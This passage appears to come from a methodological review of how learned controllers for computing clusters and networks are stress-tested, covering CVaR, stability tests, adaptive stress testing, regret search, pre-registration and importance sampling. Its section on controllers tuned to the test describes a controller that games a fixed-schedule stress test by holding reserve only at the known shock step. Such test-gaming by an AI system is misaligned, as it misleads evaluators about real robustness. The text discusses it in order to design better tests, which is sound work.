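For controllers that face rare shocks, the risk measure, CVaR, is much more informative than the spread between the 25th and 75th percentiles. In the reserve example at p = 0.005, more than three quarters of 50-step runs at full load lose nothing, so the spread is zero, the same as for the reserve. Only the CVaR differs between the two policies, at 282 for full load and 400 for the reserve.

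Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) report in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* that earlier work on learned network defence gave only the mean reward and its variance. For each setting, they trained 25 controllers, ran the finished policies for 1,000 episodes and included the worst 5% in the results. They also scored every controller by the number of compromised machines, whatever reward it had trained on. A fair comparison of greedy and risk-averse controllers needs a common score like this, because each would do well by its own objective.

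Bates and colleagues also found that the usual measurements missed attacks when the defender restored a compromised machine within the same time step, because the reward at the end of the step did not reflect them. They counted the compromised machines both during the step and at its end, and used the larger number. Averages similarly hide brief outages in service clusters. If output stops for 20 seconds, a one-minute average falls by only a third.

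### Testing for a backlog that keeps growing

None of these measures can establish that a queueing network is stable, because swings like those in the Rybko–Stolyar network outgrow any fixed test window. Mandjes, Patch and Walton (2016), in *Detecting Markov Chain Instability*, developed a statistical test that lengthens its simulations as the backlog grows. It searches a whole range of settings, such as arrival or service rates, for any that make the system unstable:

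1. Start with a backlog of x jobs and choose a setting at random from the range.
2. Simulate the network from that backlog for a number of steps that grows with x. The experiments used 0.5x + 1, which is 51 steps for 100 jobs and 5,001 for 10,000.
3. If the backlog has grown, continue from the new state. If it has shrunk by d jobs, continue from the new state with probability exp(−ηd) and otherwise return to the old one. With η = 0.1, the search accepts a fall of 10 jobs 37% of the time.
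4. Choose another setting and repeat.

The search therefore moves towards conditions in which the backlog grows. Mandjes and colleagues prove that the backlog divided by the total simulated time tends to zero if the whole range is stable, and eventually stays above some positive number if a part of the range with positive size is unstable.

In practice the test has to stop at some point, so it also needs a cut-off. The null hypothesis is that, above a certain backlog, the number of jobs falls at an average rate of at least δ, which the evaluator chooses. The test uses a random process whose backlog is always at least as large as the search's would be if the hypothesis were true. It rejects stability if the observed backlog exceeds a level that this process passes only 5% of the time, and is otherwise inconclusive. Strictly, a rejection means that the backlog does not shrink as quickly as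 the hypothesis requires, so δ should be small. But a smaller δ also makes instability harder to detect, so the simulations need to be longer.

The test on the Rybko–Stolyar network detected ordinary overload rather than the effect of priorities. Jobs of each type arrived at rate 1, the right station served 4 jobs per unit of time, and the left station's service rate μ came from a range one unit wide. With 10 million steps, the test identified instability in ranges that extended below μ = 2 and never rejected stability for ranges above 2. But both job types visit the left station, so its load is 2/μ and it is overloaded whenever μ is below 2. The exit queues that block each other have a combined load of 1/4 + 1/μ, which exceeds 1 only when μ is below 4/3, where the left station is already overloaded. A test of the priority effect would need different service times at entry and exit, such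 as the 0.1 and 0.6 used earlier.

Another of their examples, a network of switches with 52 queues in total, gives better evidence. Each switch always served its longest queue, and the test found instability below capacity. No exact stability condition was available for that network, so the researchers learned something new from the simulation.

Mandjes and colleagues acknowledge that a network could still blow up after the test ends, so failure to reject is not evidence of stability. To test a learned controller, an evaluator should freeze its parameters and treat any memory it keeps as part of the simulated state. If the controller continues to learn, its parameters are also part of that state, and a result for the frozen policy may not apply.

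### Searching for damaging conditions

Random tests may never produce a sequence of events that makes a controller fail. Adaptive stress testing trains a search program to find such a sequence. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues let this program choose disturbances, such as wind or other vehicles' movements, while the system under test responds. The program's reward depends on how likely each disturbance is and whether a failure occurs (*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, 2020). The method treats the simulator as a black box.

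The aim of the search is to find the most likely path to failure. If disturbances are independent, the probability of a path is the product of their probabilities, so the search can score each path by adding the logarithms of those probabilities. Suppose a cluster fails after one rare power cut with probability 0.005, or after three successive demand surges with probability 0.3 each. The three surges together have probability 0.027 and a score of 3 log 0.3 = −3.6, compared with log 0.005 = −5.3 for the power cut. The search should return the surges, even though the power cut needs only one event.

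Lee and colleagues also describe a differential version of adaptive stress testing, which runs two systems in parallel and looks for conditions in which only one fails. They used it to compare prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with its predecessor. An evaluator could use it to compare a learned controller with a farsighted one, which would exclude shocks that no controller could survive. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies adaptive stress testing to ship control systems.

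REGUARD, a method described by Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, searches for avoidable losses instead of likely failures. For a sequence of network conditions e, it measures the regret

R(e) = J(best reference; e) − J(controller; e),

where J is the total reward. One learner chooses the conditions and tries to make the regret large. For two of the three controllers tested, the reference was the best of several established rules under the same conditions. For the third, which sets video quality, it was an exact search a few steps ahead. Conditions that are bad for every policy produce little regret, so the search avoids them.

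The three controllers performed 43% to 64% worse than the references in the conditions that REGUARD found. In one case, Sage, which controls how fast a computer sends data, had 94% less throughput than an ordinary rule. Park, a load balancer, sent 76% of jobs to one slow server, compared with 6% under normal workloads. At least one fast server was idle in 98% of steps, even though most of the jobs were small and the fast servers could easily have handled them.

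Large regret shows that a controller performs badly but not why. Neither a short horizon nor caution explains Park's choice, since a greedy rule would have used the faster server. To identify a controller's objective, the evaluator needs reference controllers that differ from one another mainly in horizon or attitude to risk.

Like dynamic regret, this measure penalizes the reserve for every calm step, so the reserve's regret is 400 over 200 steps without a shock. If a shock follows every running step, full load produces only 100 in 200 steps and its regret is 1,500. A search over all sequences would therefore rank the reserve first even if p were one in a billion. Operators can limit the number of shocks in REGUARD by restricting the conditions it may use, but it does not weight the remaining conditions by probability. Adaptive stress testing does weight conditions by probability, but it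 may return a failure that no controller could have prevented.

Hè and colleagues prove that the regret they find is at least the worst possible regret minus the errors from an imperfect search and an imperfect reference. The size of these errors is usually unknown. The measured regret is still real, because an existing rule did that much better, but the worst possible regret may be larger.

Simple rules derived from the discovered cases also correct the controller in risky states. These rules reduced the gaps by up to 79% to 85% without harming performance in normal conditions. By contrast, retraining Sage on difficult cases raised its normalised gap in ordinary conditions from 0.009 to between 0.078 and 0.148.

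Simulations can be slow, so some methods first predict which tests are likely to fail. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model on the controller's training log and use it to generate imagined episodes. With the same number of real simulations, their best combinations found 22% to 79% more new failures than the strongest alternatives on three tasks. They also note that results can overstate success if a search only finds the known failures it started from, or if failures recorded early in training no longer occur. When they re-ran 4,547 parking tests with the finished controller, 71 recorded failures had become passes and 20 passes had become failures.

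Such predictors depend on their data. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) corrects its predictor during testing but reports that a poor initial model can slow the correction. A predictor trained on logs from calm periods would have little basis for predictions about shocks. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends spreading tests evenly over the possible conditions when nobody knows which ones cause failures and the hardest known tests reveal none. For a cluster controller, that means covering combinations of shock size, length and timing, including a second shock that arrives before the reserve has recovered.

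## Which test results can be trusted?

Many papers report that a learned controller outperforms a hand-written rule in simulation. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) re-evaluates three well-known examples for computing clusters. DeepRM divides processors and memory among waiting jobs, and Decima schedules jobs whose stages depend on one another. Rossi's 2019 autoscaler changes the number and size of a program's copies.

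### Nine predictions fixed in advance

Khilji and colleagues predicted that each learned controller would degrade more than its comparator under each of three disturbances, which makes nine predictions:

- **Delayed telemetry.** Both controllers receive old measurements, 10 seconds old in Rossi's case.
- **Heavier-tailed workloads.** A few jobs take far longer than usual.
- **Corrupted observations.** Small changes to the learned controller's inputs, chosen to alter its decisions. The comparator still receives correct data.

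Before any disturbed run, the researchers pre-registered the tests by recording the comparator, the measure, the size of the disturbance and the statistical test in a timestamped document. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists habits that increase false positives when these choices are left open, including stopping when the results look favourable, switching outcomes and reporting selectively. For example, when no real difference exists, someone who checks the results after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first result significant at the 5% level will still find a difference about 19% of the time.

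Each test used 30 pairs of runs. Both controllers in a pair faced the same workload, so an unusually busy one affected both. Nine independent tests at the 5% level would have a 37% chance of at least one false positive, so the researchers applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

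The table shows how much better each learned controller did than the comparator supplied with its software. Negative numbers mean the comparator did better.

| Controller and measure | No disturbance | Delay | Heavier tails | Corrupted observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM, slowdown of jobs | 24.5 | 195.7 | 91.8 | 23.6 |
| Rossi, cost | −85.8 | 965.1 | −106.0 | −91.0 |
| Decima, completion time | 3.0% | 716,396 | 8,044 | 2,001 |

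Seven of the nine predictions failed. The two that held both concern Rossi's controller, which was already behind without a disturbance.

The failed predictions are weak evidence of robustness, partly because the test checked which controller was ahead, not which had degraded more. Corrupted observations slightly reduced DeepRM's lead, from 24.5 to 23.6, but the prediction still counted as a failure because DeepRM stayed ahead. Under delay, DeepRM's lead grew mainly because its comparator often chose jobs it could no longer start, and did nothing in 68.6% of steps. When Khilji and colleagues let the comparator start the first job that fitted instead, DeepRM's lead shrank by 63%.

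### How a weak comparator produced a large advantage

When measurements were 10 seconds old, the learned controller cost 965 units less than the simple threshold rule included in Rossi's simulator. When Khilji and colleagues replaced that rule with a controller that follows the specification of the built-in Kubernetes autoscaler, the advantage fell to 23 units.

A delay can defeat a threshold rule, as this invented example shows. Suppose a service has enough work to keep three copies fully busy. Every second, the rule adds a copy if utilisation is above 70% and removes one if it is below 50%, keeping the total between one and ten. With up-to-date measurements, it settles at five or six copies. Now suppose measurements arrive 10 seconds late and the service starts with four copies, at 75% utilisation.

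1. The rule keeps receiving the old reading of 75%, so it adds a copy every second and reaches ten copies after six seconds.
2. At second 13, it receives the first reading below 50%. It then removes a copy every second and has only one left by second 21.
3. For the next few seconds, three times as much work arrives as the service can handle. The rule does not add copies until second 28, when readings from the shortage reach it.

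This cycle repeats every 30 seconds. In Rossi's simulator, the threshold rule also swung between its lowest and highest numbers of copies, and load repeatedly reached about three times capacity.

The Kubernetes-style controller calculates how many copies would bring utilisation to its 50% target. It decides every 15 seconds, so a 10-second-old measurement can already reflect its previous decision. It ignores deviations of less than 10% and waits through a 300-second window before removing copies. Khilji and colleagues credit the window and the tolerance for preventing the oscillation, but the collapse did not return when they removed the window, so the window cannot be essential. Across eight combinations of target and window, Rossi's advantage under delay never exceeded 62. At targets of 60% or more, the Kubernetes-style controller had the lower cost even with the delay.

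The threshold rule's weakness as a comparator would not have been visible in tests without a disturbance. In those tests, its cost was about 54 units lower than the Kubernetes-style controller's, so an evaluator choosing a comparator from those results would have picked the threshold rule, even though it collapses under disturbance.

*When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared six learning algorithms with a Kubernetes-style autoscaler on six simulated workloads. The autoscaler cost less than every learned controller except one that ran a single copy whatever the load. On bursty traffic, PPO violated the service standard 54% less often than the autoscaler but cost 24% more. PPO may have done better only because it ran more spare copies. Lowering the autoscaler's utilisation target from 70% to about 56% would also have added roughly 24% more copies,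 but the benchmark does not include that comparison.

The same controller can look like a success or a failure depending on what it is compared with. *ARGOS* (2026) tests learned controllers for online services. In its tests, PPO and DQN (a neural-network version of Q-learning) beat a fixed middle setting with every random seed. But on average they scored below a reactive threshold rule, and they were clearly worse than the best fixed setting, which the researchers had tuned in advance for each workload.

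### Verdicts that change with the test settings

Rossi's controller keeps learning while it runs. When Khilji and colleagues froze it after training, its cost without a disturbance rose from 204 to 609. Under delay, the frozen version's cost was 234 units higher than the threshold rule's, whereas the learning version's was 965 lower. An operator who plans to freeze a controller for safety therefore needs test results for the frozen version.

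Whether Decima outperformed a scheduler that divides the machines into fixed shares depended on the size of the delay. Decima finished jobs much sooner at the main setting, but the fixed-share scheduler did better in 24 of 30 pairs at a quarter of that setting. The fixed-share scheduler's advantage was small, about 13,000 units of completion time compared with Decima's lead of 716,000 at the main setting. Still, testing only one of the two sizes would have given a clear but incomplete answer. Khilji and colleagues had committed in advance to report any such reversal, even if it favoured the explanation they were arguing against.

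Decima also beat a stronger scheduler in all four conditions, so it may well be a good controller. But its published 21% improvement came from a cluster of 25 machines and a comparison that the released software cannot reproduce. The margin was 3.0% against the strongest classical scheduler in the software's standard evaluation.

A single score can also hide drawbacks. Rossi's cost function gives 90% of the weight to the service standard, 9% to resources and 1% to changes in the number or size of copies. In calm conditions, the learned controller made about 1,500 changes per test window, compared with 56 for the threshold rule, but this difference barely affects the score.

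### How much testing rare shocks need

If a shock arrives with probability p per step, a test that runs for n steps contains no shock with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The test needs about 3/p steps to have a 95% chance of containing at least one shock. In the reserve example, this means 150 steps at p = 0.02 and 4,700 at p = 0.00064, the switch point of the controller that maximises the 5% CVaR. By the same formula, 30 runs without a blackout are compatible with a blackout in almost 10% of runs.

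One shock is not enough to estimate how often shocks occur. The relative error of the estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of shocks, so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 shocks. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives figures for a robot that fails about once in 2,800 runs. At that rate, observing 100 failures would take about 280,000 runs.

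A worst-case average takes more data still, because most runs fall outside the tail. Errors in the average shortfall below the cut-off also grow by a factor of 1/α, as Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, explain. For N complete runs, the standard error of CVaR is approximately

σ / (α√N),

where σ is the standard deviation of the shortfall. For 50-step runs at full load with p = 0.005, σ is about 11. A standard error of 10 units of output therefore requires about 500 runs, or 25,000 steps, while the mean requires only about 60 runs. About 1% of runs end below the cut-off of 300, and there is a 76% chance that a set of 30 runs contains none of them. In that case the estimate cannot fall below 300, although the true CVaR is 282.

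At p = 0.00064, the worst 5% of runs contain every run with a loss. Bourigault and colleagues prove that in such cases CVaR depends only on the mean:

CVaR = (E[R] − (1 − α)R_max) / α,

where R_max is the highest possible return. At α = 0.05, an error of 1 in the mean becomes an error of 20 in CVaR. A standard error of 10 now takes about 3,600 runs, or 180,000 steps, almost 40 times as many as it takes to see one shock.

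### When importance sampling helps and when it fails

Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed in evaluation as well as in training. If the simulator raises the shock probability from 0.00064 to 0.02, about 110 weighted runs are enough instead of 3,600.

Importance-sampling weights can become unstable when many different paths lead to the same failure. *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* estimates how often the total queue at two successive stations exceeds a limit. The standard method samples some paths to an overflow often but others rarely, and the rarely sampled paths receive enormous weights. As the event became rarer, the standard method's typical error rose from 0.57 to 3.24 times the true probability. A method that weights individual states instead of whole paths kept the error below half the true probability.

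A test can also miss a type of failure. Suppose power cuts and demand surges each cause a failure in one run per 1,000. An evaluator simulates power cuts in half of all runs but surges in only one per 100,000. A test of 1,000 runs then has a 99% chance of containing no surge, in which case the estimated failure rate is about half the true rate and the apparent error is small. If one surge does occur, its weight of 100 makes the estimate about 50 times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) discusses why the problem is hard to avoid when the evaluator does not know how the system works and cannot list the separate ways it might fail.

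*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) keeps the weights bounded with a defensive mixture, a common safeguard that draws some runs from the natural distribution. If 10% of runs come from that distribution, no weight can exceed 10. This limits how much one unusual run can skew the result, but the test in the example would still have a 90% chance of containing no surge.

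If the simulator can restart from any state, the evaluator can sample more often from the states that most affect the tail. Bourigault and colleagues find these states with a short pilot test. In 18 inventory problems with supply disruptions, the median squared error of their method was 0.61 times that of sampling every state equally, compared with 2.56 times for complete runs. The pilot can miss a rare outcome, so a safer version bases half of the sampling on how often the controller visits each state. Its median squared error was 0.69 times that of equal sampling.

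When losses have no practical upper limit, as with a growing backlog, one extreme run can dominate the average. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla, 2019) derives error bounds for such heavy-tailed losses, using an estimator that truncates extreme values.

### Rankings that differ between environments

In *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)*, Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) trained controllers to decide how long each bus should wait at a stop. They also tested their method on simulated robots under changing gravity. RE-SAC keeps several estimates of each action's value and can lower the value of actions on which the estimates disagree. They compared it with algorithms including SAC, a standard algorithm; DSAC, which learns the whole distribution of returns; and BAC, which makes more use of past successes.

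Gravity changed every 20,000 steps and ranged from one-thousandth to 1,000 times its normal strength. The table gives the average return over 40 gravity settings and five training runs, then the average over the worst quarter of settings.

| Controller | Ant | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-SAC | 3,866 / 1,208 | 5,328 / 740 | 527 / 109 |
| DSAC | 4,642 / 383 | 6,144 / 905 | 528 / 110 |
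| BAC | 3,383 / 108 | 5,074 / 1,226 | 728 / 137 |
| SAC | 3,912 / 1,093 | 4,610 / −266 | 496 / 109 |

On Ant, a four-legged robot, DSAC had the highest mean return, but RE-SAC's worst-quarter return was more than three times DSAC's. BAC had the lowest worst-quarter return of the four methods on Ant and the highest on HalfCheetah. On Walker2d, BAC had both the highest mean and the highest worst-quarter return. A good worst-quarter result in one environment is therefore weak evidence of how a method will do in another.

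The worst quarter here consists of the hardest gravity settings, so it differs from a CVaR over runs, which averages the worst runs. RE-SAC also used different settings for each robot, and its penalty for disagreement was strongest on Ant and zero on HalfCheetah. In a wider test that varied the robots' mass, inertia and joint damping, BAC had the best average rank by mean return, although RE-SAC still won all three comparisons on Ant.

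The bus results are another reason to test simple rules alongside learned controllers. A rule that holds a bus when it is closer to the bus ahead than to the bus behind scored −437,000 in its single run. The learned controller with ten value estimates averaged −446,000 on two later training seeds.

### What simulators leave out

In *Accurate Simulation of Distributed Training Jobs with Network Contention Modeling*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the same 30 jobs on two physical servers and in existing cluster simulators. A simulator that ignored competition for the network misestimated average completion time by 74%, and one that added a fixed 10% delay to each job was almost as inaccurate. In separate tests with two jobs at a time, sharing the network lengthened each training step by 33% on average and by up to 114%. A slow job also keeps its processors for longer, which delays the jobs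 waiting behind it. The servers' slow link probably made contention worse than it would be in a modern data centre.

Some simulators omit the interactions that turn a fault into a cascade. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) acknowledges that its simulator leaves out resource contention and treats failures as independent, whereas real ones often share a cause. Two power supplies that each fail 1% of the time will fail together 0.01% of the time if their failures are independent, but 1% of the time if the same fault disables both. Similarly, a simulator that leaves out repeated requests would wrongly show the server in the retry storm recovering after the surge.

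Comparing two controllers on the same simulated workload shows only which one performs better inside the simulator. Khilji and colleagues argue that the comparison remains valid whatever the simulator omits, but an omission can affect one controller more than the other. Rossi's controller makes about 27 times as many changes as the threshold rule, so its performance would suffer more if each change briefly disrupted the service.

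*Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) measured how traffic-signal controllers perform in conditions that differ from training, using a second, modified simulator in place of real roads. Performance fell with every type of mismatch, most of all when signals responded late. Predicting the traffic for the time when a delayed signal would take effect recovered much of that loss. For most other mismatches, a remedy that worked on one road network could fail on another, and sometimes every remedy made the controller worse.

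### Controllers tuned to the test

A published stress test can become a training target. Suppose a test of the reserve example always lasts 200 steps and contains one shock, after step 100. A controller that observes the time can run at full load on every step except step 100, when it holds the reserve. It produces 1,998 and has no outage, while a controller that always holds the reserve produces 1,600. When shocks come at random times, the first controller performs almost exactly like one that always runs at full load.

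Random timing prevents this trick, but a controller can still adapt to the sizes and types of shock in the test. Evaluators can keep some types hidden until training is complete, and they should give the learned controller and the controllers it is compared with the same opportunity for tuning. In the benchmark by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, PPO trained on one varying workload had no violations on steady, periodic or gradually rising traffic. It averaged 14 violations on bursty traffic and 19 on sudden spikes, which were not included in its training.

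### What a credible report should state

At a minimum, readers need to know:

- which comparators the researchers used, including the controller that operators use now, and how they tuned each one
- whether the learned controller kept learning during the test
- how often shocks occurred, how large they were and how long they lasted, both in training and in the test, with results for several sizes
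- how many shocks, complete runs and separately trained controllers each figure rests on
- the mean and the CVaR with their margins of error, and separate figures for output, violations, recovery and control changes
- what the simulator omits, and how its predictions compare with measurements from a physical system
- which choices the researchers fixed before testing, and the result of every planned test, including the unfavourable ones
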